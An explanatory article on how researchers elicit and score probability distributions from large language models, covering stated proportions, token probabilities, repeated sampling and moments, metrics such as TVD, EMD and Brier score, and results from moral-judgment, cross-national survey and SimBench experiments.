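# Eliciting calibrated probability distributions from large language models

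## What it means to ask a model for a distribution, and how the answer is scored

A large language model is a program that uses patterns in a very large body of text to compute which piece of text is likely to come next. Most users take a single answer from it, but it can also give a probability distribution, which lists the possible answers with probabilities that add up to 1. Social scientists use these distributions to estimate how a population would answer a survey, forecasters to express the chances of future events, and engineers to decide how far to trust a model's answer. The probabilities are useful only if they match something outside the model, and most of the research consists of checking whether they do.

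*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) gives the example question "How much do you trust vaccines?", with the options "a lot", "somewhat", "not much" and "not at all". Suppose that in some group 40% of people answer "a lot", 35% "somewhat", 15% "not much" and 10% "not at all". A model that has to pick one option for this group does best with "a lot", even though that is wrong for 60% of the group. It would also do best with "a lot" for a group where 95% of people chose that option, so the answer alone doesn't show that a quarter of the first group has little or no trust in vaccines.

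### Four ways to get a distribution

The simplest way to get a distribution from a model is to ask for a stated distribution, in which the model writes out a probability for every option as part of its answer. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how well models predict the answers of groups, does this with instruction-tuned models, which have been trained further to follow instructions and behave as assistants. The model is asked for the percentage of the group that would choose each option, in whole numbers that sum to 100. This method requires only the model's text output. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) introduced the name "verbalized probability" for a probability written out this way, and many papers still use it.

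The wording of a request can affect the probabilities a model gives. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) prompts GPT-5-mini to avoid probabilities of 0 and 1 except in extreme cases and to assign some probability to neighbouring options. Some of the spread in the reply may therefore come from the instruction rather than from what the model has learned about people.

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) in its vocabulary. If the prompt ends where a letter from A to D should follow, a researcher can read off the probabilities of those four letters and rescale them to sum to 1. This requires either a model with open weights or an API (the interface through which other programs call a model) that returns the probabilities, usually as logarithms. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, could use this method with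 GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash because their APIs return token probabilities. But many providers return only the most likely tokens (20 in OpenAI's case), so an unpopular option can end up without a probability, as Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Survey Response Generation*. Answers longer than one token take more computation. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) estimates that one distribution over 300 airports requires 300 to 900 passes through the model.

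It is also somewhat unclear what token probabilities are probabilities of. Lin and colleagues observed that they measure uncertainty over ways of phrasing a claim, so when a claim has many paraphrases, each may get a low probability however certain the claim is. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) makes a related point with a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A model that tries to predict the next toss as accurately as possible should answer "heads" every time, so it should give the token "heads" a probability near 1, not 0.7. It should answer 0.7 only when asked for the probability itself. Wagner and Abend conclude that the sound way to get probabilities about the world is to have the model state them, although someone still has to check that the stated numbers form a valid distribution. On opinion polls, stated distributions usually fit human answers better than token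 probabilities do.

Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question many times and counting the answers. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked for a rating of each moral scenario 500 times at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token; at 1.0 the model normally draws tokens at the probabilities it has computed. The method works with any model that returns text, but each draw requires a separate call. When the answer is a single token, the frequencies approach the token probabilities, so sampling mostly gives a noisy estimate of the probabilities that a closed API hides. It also reproduces their faults. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, repeated requests for one travel destination returned very few different places, while a single stated distribution covered 34 or 35.

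The noise depends on the number of draws. With 500, the standard error of a 40% share is about 2 percentage points. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* uses only five in its sampling variant, so a share can only move in steps of 20 points. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes a version that uses less compute, in which the model writes 30 sampled answers in one string of digits, but 30 is still a small sample.

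The last method is to ask the model for moments, which are numbers that summarize a distribution, chiefly its mean (the average answer) and standard deviation (the typical distance from that average). Like asking for a stated distribution, this needs only text and can take a single call, but researchers must then convert the two numbers into shares. Dillion and colleagues do so by cutting off a normal (bell-shaped) curve at the ends of the scale, drawing 1,000 simulated answers from it, and rounding each to the nearest option. This curve has only one peak, so it cannot represent a group split into two camps. Their expanded version therefore also asks for skewness (how lopsided the distribution is), kurtosis (how heavy its tails are) and, where there are two peaks, their positions.

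Whichever numbers a researcher requests, software has to read them, and this is the job of structured output. The usual format is JSON, a plain-text notation that pairs each label with a value, for instance the option letter A with the number 40. A schema lists the labels and the kinds of value that a reply may contain, and some systems enforce it by blocking every token that would break the format, as Ahnert and colleagues did. An ordinary JSON schema cannot require four numbers to sum to 1, so researchers often rescale them afterwards. Nor does it have any bearing on whether 40 is a good estimate. All the instruction-tuned models that Hu and colleagues tested returned valid JSON, some perhaps only after retries, and yet the distributions from OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct were on average further from the human answers than an equal split over the options would have been. (Other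 experiments did not get a usable answer for every question, which causes problems of its own.)

### Disagreement among people and uncertainty about a fact

Suppose a model returns 60, 25, 10 and 5% for the vaccine question. These are estimates of the share of the group that chooses each option, and a survey asking the group this one question can check them. The model's numbers are scored against the observed shares, which are called the reference distribution.

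Now suppose the model returns the same four numbers for an exam question, which has one right option and so no shares to count. If the second option turns out to be right, that does not refute the 25%, since things with a 25% chance do happen, so checking the numbers takes many questions. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) gives the requirement for the numbers 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Across all the questions that receive exactly these numbers, the first option must be right 60% of the time, the second 20%, and the other two 10% each. This agreement between probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. Few questions ever receive exactly the same four numbers, so most studies use a weaker test, which checks whether the option with the highest probability is right as often as that probability implies.

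Opinion in a population can vary widely even when the model's uncertainty about that variation is small, for example when the model has excellent grounds for believing that the population is evenly split. Dillion and colleagues therefore asked separately for the expected standard deviation of people's ratings and for the model's confidence in its own rating.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, showed that calibration error can rank a perfect predictor of human answers below an ordinary model. They used a dataset in which 100 people had judged how two sentences relate, choosing among three labels, and treated the majority label as the right answer. They then scored an imaginary predictor that outputs the exact human shares. Its top label always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is lower wherever people disagree.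 Its expected calibration error, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.25, while RoBERTa, an ordinary language model of the time, got a better score of 0.14. On the vaccine question, the same procedure would penalize a prediction that matched the human shares exactly, because it gives only 40% to the option counted as right. Baan and colleagues propose measuring how far the predicted shares are from the observed ones on each question instead.

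### Distance to the observed shares

The most common distance is the total variation distance (TVD). Write $p_k$ for the share of people who choose option $k$ and $q_k$ for the model's figure. Then

$$\text{TVD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and it equals the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other. For the vaccine question the figures are these:

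| Option | People | Model | Gap | Gap in running totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, a lot | 40% | 60% | 20 | 20 |
| 2, somewhat | 35% | 25% | 10 | 10 |
| 3, not much | 15% | 10% | 5 | 5 |
| 4, not at all | 10% | 5% | 5 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 40 percentage points, and half of that gives a TVD of 0.20, which means a fifth of the model's probability would have to move to match the target distribution.

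TVD takes no notice of where the misplaced probability went. Starting from the human shares, move 20 points from "a lot" to "somewhat" and the TVD is 0.20; move them to "not at all" instead and it is still 0.20, although the second error is plainly worse. The earth mover's distance (EMD, also called the Wasserstein distance) counts the steps along the scale as well. With $P_k$ and $Q_k$ for the running totals up to option $k$,

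$$\text{EMD} = \sum_k |P_k - Q_k|$$

Under EMD, the two errors just described score 0.20 and 0.60. For the model in the table, the EMD is 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.35. Some papers divide by the largest possible value, which is 3 on a four-option scale, and some then subtract the result from 1 so that higher is better. Liu and colleagues do both, so this model would get about 0.88 on their alignment score. EMD only makes sense for ordered options. For a choice between parties, which have no order, Ahnert and colleagues use TVD.

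The Jensen-Shannon distance compares each distribution with the average of the two. It rests on entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

With four options, entropy runs from 0 bits when everyone agrees to 2 bits for an even split. In the example, the people's answers have an entropy of 1.80 bits and the model's distribution has 1.49, so the model understates how much people disagree. Entropy alone cannot show that a distribution is right, because reversing the order of the four percentages leaves it unchanged. If $m$ is the average of $p$ and $q$, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is $H(m)$ minus the average of $H(p)$ and $H(q)$, and the Jensen-Shannon distance is its square root. Here the divergence is 0.03 and the distance is 0.17. Some papers report the divergence and others the distance, so their numbers are not always directly comparable.

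The same error appears in the mean and standard deviation. With the options coded 1 to 4, the mean is 1.95 for the people and 1.60 for the model, and the standard deviations are about 0.97 and 0.86. The model's group is too trusting, and its answers vary too little. However, correct moments do not guarantee correct shares. A normal curve with the true mean and standard deviation, cut off at 1 and 4 and rounded to the nearest option, gives roughly 19, 48, 28 and 5%. Its TVD from the real answers is 0.26, which is worse than that of the model's stated distribution. The curve fits badly because the scale is short and the most popular answer is at one end.

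Is 0.20 a good score, then? An even split of 25% per option, which takes no knowledge of anyone, has a TVD of 0.25 here. Hu and colleagues build this comparison into their benchmark score:

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD of the model}}{\text{TVD of an even split}}\right)$$

The model in the example would get 20 out of 100. In practice, the divisor is the average for the whole dataset, because the formula doesn't work on a question where people split evenly. A low TVD can result from the model's skill or from people's answers being nearly even.

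### Calibration and honest reporting

For questions with one right answer, or events that either happen or do not, the standard summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m|$$

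Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. If a model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 75 right, the gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin is 0.15.

ECE doesn't measure how informative forecasts are, a problem weather forecasters knew about long before anyone computed an ECE. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, discusses ten occasions for which forecasts were made, three of which had rain. A forecaster who gave a 30% chance of rain every time would have been perfectly calibrated but wouldn't have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use the term sharpness for how concentrated forecasts are. Good forecasts are as sharp as they can be while staying calibrated.

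The Brier score takes account of both. For each forecast it adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened, where the option that occurred counts as 1 and the others as 0:

$$\text{Brier score} = \sum_k (q_k - o_k)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and they range from 0 for certainty in the right option to 2 for certainty in a wrong one. The actual forecasts in Brier's example averaged 0.19, and a constant forecast of 30% would have averaged 0.42. Many later papers, including the one by Lin and colleagues, use only the squared error on a single probability, which is exactly half of Brier's score for yes-or-no questions. Always answering 50% then scores 0.25.

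Brier also wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by "hedging", or reporting a probability other than the one they believed. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%. Under the single-probability version of the score, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 100% gives 0.30, and reporting 50% gives 0.25. In general, if a forecaster believes the probability is $b$ and reports $r$, the expected score is $b(1-b) + (r-b)^2$, which is lowest when $r = b$. A scoring rule is proper if the honest report has the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well.

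Many reasonable-looking rules fail this test. With absolute error instead of squared error, an honest report of 70% gets an average penalty of 0.42, while a false report of 100% gets only 0.30, so the rule rewards exaggeration. TVD has the same defect when the reference is one person's answer instead of the shares of a whole group. Someone who knew the true shares on the vaccine question and reported them would average a TVD of 0.685 against randomly chosen individuals, but could lower it to 0.60 by putting all the probability on "a lot". A comparison by TVD therefore needs enough respondents to estimate the group's shares accurately.

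Economists use proper scoring rules to set payments in experiments. *Eliciting a Distribution* works through one such design, which asks participants how likely a quiz score is to fall in each of several ranges and pays them so that truthful reports give the best chance of a bonus. A language model prompted without a reward has no incentive to hedge. Using a proper rule still matters when comparing models, because an improper rule can rank an overconfident model above one with accurate probabilities. It also matters if developers train a model on the score.

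For an unknown quantity, such as a city's population, a model may instead give an interval that should contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 90%. Interval coverage is the share of true values that fall inside their intervals, which should be near 90% for 90% intervals. Like ECE, coverage ignores sharpness, so a model can achieve high coverage with intervals too wide to be useful. Gneiting and Raftery recommend an interval score that penalizes every interval for its width and, when the true value falls outside, adds a penalty proportional to how far outside it falls.

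## Moral judgments: asking for proportions, or for a mean and standard deviation

In 2023 Danica Dillion and three co-authors reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. Agreement on averages does not show whether a model can also predict how much people disagree, and later experiments suggested that models could not. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of a scenario in which a man stops his wife from leaving home or having contact with others. On a scale from −4 to 4, the standard deviation was 1.65 for people's ratings and 0.04 for GPT-4o-mini's.

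Dillion and colleagues replied in June 2026 that much of this narrowness comes from the way researchers question the models. They used 144 short scenarios, of which 72 came from the 2023 study and 72 were rewritten versions with a different moral meaning. A nationally representative US sample of 727 people rated the scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-3-32B. For a second test, they gave GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B a set of 38 questions about family life and gender roles that the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) had asked people in 32 countries.

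### How close the averages are

All four models ordered the scenarios much as people did. The correlation with people's average ratings ranged from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5. The mean squared error against those averages was 1.92 for GPT-3.5, 1.37 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.00 for GPT-5, but only 0.57 for Qwen.

If we take square roots, GPT-5 typically missed by about 1 point on the scale and Qwen by about 0.75. Some of this error comes from noise in the human averages. When Dillion and colleagues repeatedly split the human raters in half, the averages of the two halves differed by 0.23 points. The comparison is rough because squaring gives large misses extra weight, but every model was clearly further from the human averages than the two halves were from each other.

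GPT-5 had the highest correlation but a larger error than Qwen, which is possible because stretching the scale doesn't change the correlation. If people's averages for three acts are −2, 0 and 2 and a model gives −3, 0 and 3, the correlation is 1 and the mean squared error is 0.67. Models do seem to stretch the scale this way. A study led by Matthew Grizzard found clear gaps between ChatGPT's ratings and people's in 52 of 60 situations despite a high correlation, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). ChatGPT tended to rate good acts as better, and bad acts as worse, than people did.

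The older scenarios had appeared in published research, so they may have been in the models' training data. Correlations were higher for the older scenarios (0.97 to 0.98) than for the rewritten ones (0.89 to 0.95), but the average error size did not differ significantly.

### Five methods on the same scenarios

Dillion and colleagues then compared five ways of getting a whole distribution over the nine ratings.

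The baseline was repeated sampling, with 500 ratings of each scenario. The model was asked how ethical the scenario is, which is a request for its own opinion. In the other methods, it was asked what a sample of human participants would answer, so those methods differ from the baseline in both the form of the answer and whose opinion the model has to give.

For the proportions method, the model returned one JSON object with the probability that participants would choose each of the nine ratings. This method and the remaining ones used a temperature of 0, which makes a model pick the most likely token at every step.

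The mean-plus-SD method needs only the expected mean and standard deviation of people's ratings, which it converts into shares with a truncated normal curve. The researchers used a separate prompt to ask for the standard deviation alone, because they had found that this estimate worked better than the one from a longer questionnaire. If they judged this by comparing the estimates with the human data, the choice gave the method a small advantage.

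The expanded method used the longer questionnaire. In a single reply, the model gave its own rating, all the moments, the position and weight of any peaks, and finally the nine probabilities.

The hybrid method required no prompt of its own. It averaged the nine shares from the proportions method with the nine from the mean-plus-SD method, or used one set alone if the other was missing. For example, if the proportions method puts 50% of people on a rating and the mean-plus-SD method puts 16% there, the hybrid puts 33%.

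Each cell below gives the TVD, the EMD and the Jensen-Shannon distance, in that order. Lower is better, and the EMD is in points on the scale.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 | Qwen-3-32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.65 / 1.43 / 0.56 | 0.61 / 1.18 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 1.10 / 0.49 | 0.63 / 1.16 / 0.55 | 0.61 / 1.22 / 0.53 |
| Proportions | 0.47 / 1.61 / 0.42 | 0.38 / 1.13 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.61 / 0.24 | 0.55 / 1.92 / 0.48 | 0.42 / 1.32 / 0.37 |
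| Mean + SD | 0.32 / 0.72 / 0.28 | 0.34 / 0.79 / 0.29 | 0.30 / 0.65 / 0.27 | 0.37 / 1.02 / 0.33 | 0.33 / 0.80 / 0.29 |
| Expanded moments | 0.46 / 0.82 / 0.40 | 0.46 / 1.00 / 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.74 / 0.36 | 0.43 / 0.86 / 0.37 | 0.44 / 0.86 / 0.38 |
| Hybrid | 0.35 / 1.03 / 0.32 | 0.31 / 0.81 / 0.29 | 0.27 / 0.61 / 0.24 | 0.39 / 1.15 / 0.35 | 0.33 / 0.90 / 0.30 |

Repeated sampling had the worst TVD for every model. If a model gives the same rating every time, its TVD is the share of people who chose any other rating, so always choosing a rating that 39% of people chose would give a TVD of 0.61. A higher temperature may not help much. In the travel experiment of *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the repeated answers and the stated distribution only from 0.64 to 0.61.

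GPT-5's TVD of 0.27 is well above the score a perfect prediction would get, which is somewhat under 0.1 by a rough estimate. Dillion and colleagues don't report that score, but it can be estimated from their other figures. With ratings as spread out as these, a gap of 0.23 between half-samples implies about 90 raters per scenario. With that many raters, chance alone would put the observed shares at a TVD of somewhat under 0.1 from the true ones.

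They also give no score for a naive prediction, such as the same distribution for every immoral act. This matters because when models in *Beyond Averages* (2026) predicted how many units of a product people would buy, their averages looked good, but no model's distribution beat a baseline that ignored the experimental conditions.

### What a mean and a standard deviation leave out

Suppose a model states that people's ratings of a kind act will have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The researcher draws a normal curve with those values and cuts it off at 4, since nobody can answer 5. (The cut at −4 is too far away to matter here.) The cut removes about a quarter of the curve, all of it from the upper end, so what remains has a lower mean and less spread. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the stated values,

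$$b = \frac{4-\mu}{\sigma} = 0.667, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\varphi(b)}{\Phi(b)} = \frac{0.319}{0.748} = 0.427$$

where $\varphi(b)$ is the height of the standard normal curve at $b$ and $\Phi(b)$ is the area to its left. The new mean and standard deviation are

$$\mu - \sigma\lambda = 2.36, \qquad \sigma\sqrt{1 - b\lambda - \lambda^2} = 1.09$$

The scored distribution therefore no longer has the mean and standard deviation the model gave. Rounding also distorts it, because a rating of 3 covers values from 2.5 to 3.5, while a rating of 4 covers only those from 3.5 to 4. The result is about 16% for a rating of 4, 35% for 3, 28% for 2, 15% for 1 and 6% for all lower ratings.

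As on the vaccine question, even a correct mean and standard deviation can give the wrong shares when answers pile up at one end of the scale. If 57% of a group answer 4, 17% answer 3, 9% answer 2, 6% answer 1, 7% answer 0 and 4% answer −1, the mean is 2.99 and the standard deviation is 1.47. The model's two numbers are almost exactly right for this group, yet the distribution rebuilt from them has a TVD of 0.46 from the group's answers. Adjusting the curve would not fix this, because a normal curve cut off at 4 with a mean of 3 cannot have a standard deviation above 1.

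The loss is greater when people split into two opposing groups. If half of a population answers −3 and the other half 3, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 3. A normal curve with those values peaks at 0, which nobody answered, and puts only about 10% on each of −3 and 3. Its TVD from the actual answers is 0.80. Spreading the probability evenly over all nine ratings, with no knowledge of the population, would give a slightly better TVD of 0.78.

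The expanded method can represent this population, because the model can report two peaks of equal weight, but it had a worse TVD than the plain mean and standard deviation for all four models. Perhaps few of the scenarios divided people so neatly, or perhaps models estimate skewness and kurtosis so badly that the extra numbers increase the error overall. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

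### Which method suited which model

For GPT-3.5, the mean and standard deviation worked best on all three measures. Its stated proportions were better than repeated sampling by TVD but worse by EMD (1.61 against 1.43). The two measures can disagree because a single spike, though too narrow, is often close to most people's answers. If everyone answers −3, a spike at −4 has an EMD of only 1, while an even spread over the nine ratings has an EMD of 3.2. A poorly spread distribution can therefore have a worse EMD than a single spike. Averaged across the four models, proportions were also worse than repeated sampling by EMD (1.32 against 1.22).

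Unlike the other models, GPT-5 did well with proportions, which halved its TVD from 0.54 to 0.27 and cut its EMD from 1.10 to 0.61. Its hybrid scores matched these to two decimal places, so adding the mean and standard deviation had no measurable effect.

GPT-4o-mini gained more from the hybrid. Its TVD was 0.38 with proportions, 0.34 with the mean and standard deviation, and 0.31 with the average of the two distributions. Averaging two distributions always gives a TVD no higher than the average of their TVDs, which here is 0.36. The further drop to 0.31 came from errors in opposite directions that partly cancelled.

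Qwen did best when asked for moments. The mean and standard deviation gave its lowest TVD, and the expanded version gave its lowest EMD. Its proportions were poor, and it returned usable ones for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. They were still its weakest directly requested distributions when Dillion and colleagues compared all the methods on the same scenarios.

These four models are too few, and differ in too many ways, to show that only newer models can state proportions. GPT-4o-mini is newer than GPT-3.5, but OpenAI also built it to be small and cheap. Qwen comes from another developer, with different training data, and it had the best averages and the worst proportions of the four. A fair test of whether newer models do better would compare successive models of similar size from one family. The results show only that GPT-5, the newest of the three OpenAI models, was the best of them with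 every method.

When asked for proportions, GPT-5 did worse on the 72 rewritten scenarios (TVD 0.31) than on the older ones (an implied TVD of about 0.23). The rewritten scenarios may be harder, but GPT-5 may also have learned something about the older ones in training.

### Family values in 32 countries

The survey removes one weakness of the first experiment, in which the repeated-sampling prompt asked for the model's own opinion. The prompt now told the model to answer as one randomly selected participant, but the 500 answers were still a poor match. Each cell below gives the TVD and the EMD for the 36 questions with fixed options, with the answers from all countries pooled. Dillion and colleagues treated the other two questions, which ask for a number, as exploratory.

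| Method | GPT-4.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.52 / 0.85 | 0.55 / 0.90 |
| Persona prompting | not run | 0.37 / 0.60 |
| Expanded moments | 0.28 / 0.42 | 0.35 / 0.53 |
| Mean + SD | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.30 / 0.47 |
| Proportions | 0.13 / 0.28 | 0.24 / 0.50 |
| Hybrid | 0.17 / 0.27 | 0.25 / 0.44 |

Persona prompting is meant to make single answers more varied. The researchers drew 500 real participants from each country and gave Llama their sex, age, country, education, employment, religion and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. Llama answered every question as each of these people. The pooled answers fitted better than those from plain repetition but worse than those from a single request for proportions, which needs one call instead of 500 per country. The persona answers only weakly predicted those of the individual participants, with a correlation of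 0.28.

The models predicted averages less accurately here than on the moral scenarios. The correlation across questions and countries was 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Llama. The hybrid had the lowest EMD in 21 of the 32 countries for GPT-4.1 and in 26 for Llama.

Both models estimated average answers worst for Japan. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of other cultures. Errors in the family survey don't divide so simply between Western and other countries. Llama estimated averages best for India and South Africa, and both models did badly on France.

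The answers date from 2022, but earlier rounds of the same module go back to 1988, and the ISSP (2026) has published them in a combined dataset. A model that had learned from reports on those rounds could get some of the distributions roughly right from memory.

### Better prompts or better models?

Dillion and colleagues attribute the improvement to the prompts, and their table supports this. Asking GPT-3.5 for a mean and standard deviation instead of sampling it repeatedly lowers the TVD by 0.33, to 0.32. Switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 while still sampling repeatedly lowers it by only 0.11, to 0.54.

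The choice of model matters much more with proportions. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 lowers the TVD by 0.20 and the EMD by a full point, more than any change of prompt did for either model on the same measure. So the claim holds well for the mean and standard deviation, which even GPT-3.5 could estimate usefully, but less well for proportions, which became the better choice only with GPT-5.

Two other experiments varied the prompt on political and social questions. In one of them, *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) asked GPT-4o-mini 84 policy questions for each of 20 demographic groups. The model either answered 20 times as a member of the group or stated the group's distribution once. The stated distribution was closer to the real answers for 1,299 of the 1,680 question-group pairs. On average, the standard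 deviation was 0.42 too small for the simulated individuals' answers and 0.04 too large for the stated distributions. Because both prompts used the same model and concerned the group's views, this is cleaner evidence of the prompt's effect than the moral scenarios provide.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, also varied the model. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B the demographic details of real respondents and asked for either one answer or a distribution. On US social attitudes, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the pooled predictions and the human shares fell from 0.056–0.090 with single answers to 0.011–0.023 with distributions. With single answers, the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, came closest to the human shares on both US social attitudes and a survey of values in 63 countries. But most of the distributions it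 gave on the values survey were unusable, so asking for a distribution helps only if the model can follow the prompt.

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, tested ten models by sampling repeated answers and found that even the best were far from people's judgments. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from an online forum where users judge whether someone behaved acceptably, and prompted the models once for every human judgment. GPT-4o-mini and the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini missed the share of "acceptable" judgments by about 25 percentage points on average, Claude models by about 28, and the others by more. The models were accurate where nearly everyone agreed, but the GPT models' error rose to about 34 points where people were evenly divided, often because a model kept giving the same verdict. Random personas did not improve on the plain prompt, but mixing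 several models' answers helped a little.

Asking for a distribution does not correct all of a model's errors about people. Chen and colleagues found that models exaggerate how far a person's group determines their opinions. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated such links at least as much when asked for a distribution as when asked for single answers. A model can therefore predict national shares well while overstating the differences between liberals and conservatives.

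Models may also err because they miss changes in a scenario's wording. Schröder and colleagues altered a few words in 30 of the 2023 scenarios so that the meaning changed greatly. When someone cuts off an elder's beard to "shave" him instead of to "shame" him, people's average rating rises from −2.94 to 0.48, but GPT-4o-mini's moved only from −3.90 to −3.82. Dillion and colleagues object that people found many of the altered scenarios confusing, such as one about rescuing a tree from an injured kitten. The shaving scenario is not very confusing, though. In Dillion and colleagues' analysis, the alterations increased the models' errors by 1.08 points, and by a statistically insignificant 0.44 after allowing for people's confusion and disagreement. With only 30 pairs, the uncertainty range for the 0.44 estimate is −0.21 to 1.08, so the analysis does not rule out a real failure to notice changes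 of meaning.

### Predicting disagreement, and predicting one's own error

To test whether models can identify scenarios that divide people, Dillion and colleagues had the three GPT models estimate the standard deviation of people's ratings for each scenario. The correlation with the real standard deviation was 0.32 for GPT-3.5, 0.35 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.53 for GPT-5. Even GPT-5's estimates explained only a little over a quarter of the variance in the real standard deviations, so the models could often identify a divisive scenario but not reliably estimate how divisive it was. A simpler 1-to-7 rating of expected disagreement did about as well, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.49. GPT-5 was much better at predicting which scenarios people would find confusing, with a correlation of 0.81, against 0.31 for GPT-3.5.

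The models also rated their own confidence from 1 to 7. They tended to be less confident where people disagreed more, and this was clearest for GPT-5. But their confidence poorly predicted how far their averages were from people's. Higher confidence went with slightly smaller errors for GPT-3.5 (a correlation of −0.21) and slightly larger ones for GPT-4o-mini (0.20), and had no relation to error for GPT-5 (−0.02).

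The abstract calls the models' estimates of their own error "poorly calibrated", which is stronger than this test allows. A rating of 6 out of 7 is not a probability, so there is no frequency it should match. The prompt also asked how confident the model was in its own moral rating, and a model could be confident that an act is wrong while being very uncertain how a sample of Americans would rate it.

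The family survey used a better question by asking the model how confident it was in its estimate of people's average answer. Across questions and countries, Llama's confidence was modestly related to its accuracy (−0.22), while GPT-4.1's was almost unrelated (−0.04). With the answers from all countries pooled, GPT-4.1 was more confident on the questions where its errors were larger.

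## SimBench: 45 models and the answers of groups in 20 datasets

The experiments on moral judgments covered too few models to separate the effects of size, age and training. SimBench, which Hu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tests 45 models on the same questions. The subjects range from national politics to gambling and jokes.

### Turning datasets into targets

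In each of the 20 datasets, people either choose between actions (such as two lotteries), describe themselves, judge something (such as how funny a joke is) or answer factual questions. For factual questions, the target is still the share of people who gave each answer, so a model has to predict what share answered wrongly.

Hu and colleagues converted every question to multiple choice in English, with a single letter for each option. They calculated the share of each group's participants who chose each option and wrote a short description of each group, such as "You are an Amazon Mechanical Turk worker from the United States." Pairing every question with every available group gives 10.9 million targets, too many to run, so they drew two smaller sets.

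The population set has 7,167 cases, with at most 500 from any dataset. Each case covers all of a dataset's participants together. The demographic set has 6,343 cases from five large surveys. Each case covers a group of at least 300 respondents who share one characteristic, such as an age range or a religion. Hu and colleagues favoured questions on which the groups differ most, so this set is harder than an ordinary survey would be.

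### What the score means

To score a question, SimBench divides the model's TVD by the average TVD of an even split over the whole dataset, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies by 100. A score of 100 means the model matched the human shares exactly. An even split averages 0 over a dataset. Negative scores, which have no fixed lower limit, mean the model did worse than an even split does on average.

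Averaging the denominator over the dataset keeps questions with nearly even answers from dominating the result. Suppose people divide 51 to 49 on a yes-or-no question and a model predicts 55 to 45. The model's TVD is 0.04 and the even split's is 0.01, so dividing by the even split's TVD on that question would give a score of −300. If the even split's average TVD over the dataset is 0.25, dividing by that average gives a score of 84. A model's average score on a dataset then depends only on the ratio of its average TVD to the even split's.

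Even a perfect forecaster would score below 100, because some targets are based on few answers. The "number game" dataset, in which people judge whether a number fits a pattern, has about 10 answers per question, and the lottery dataset has about 17. If a population is split evenly, the share in a sample of 10 will differ from 50% by about 12 percentage points on average, and the share in a sample of 17 by about 10.

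### Larger models do better, up to a point

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best score, 40.80, with a 95% confidence interval of 39.96 to 41.64. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 followed with about 34.5 each. Of the 45 models, 34 scored below 20, including ten that scored below 0.

Claude's average TVD was 0.191, 45% lower than the 0.348 for an even split. The score is a little lower than 45 because each dataset has its own denominator, so errors count more in datasets where people's answers are nearly even.

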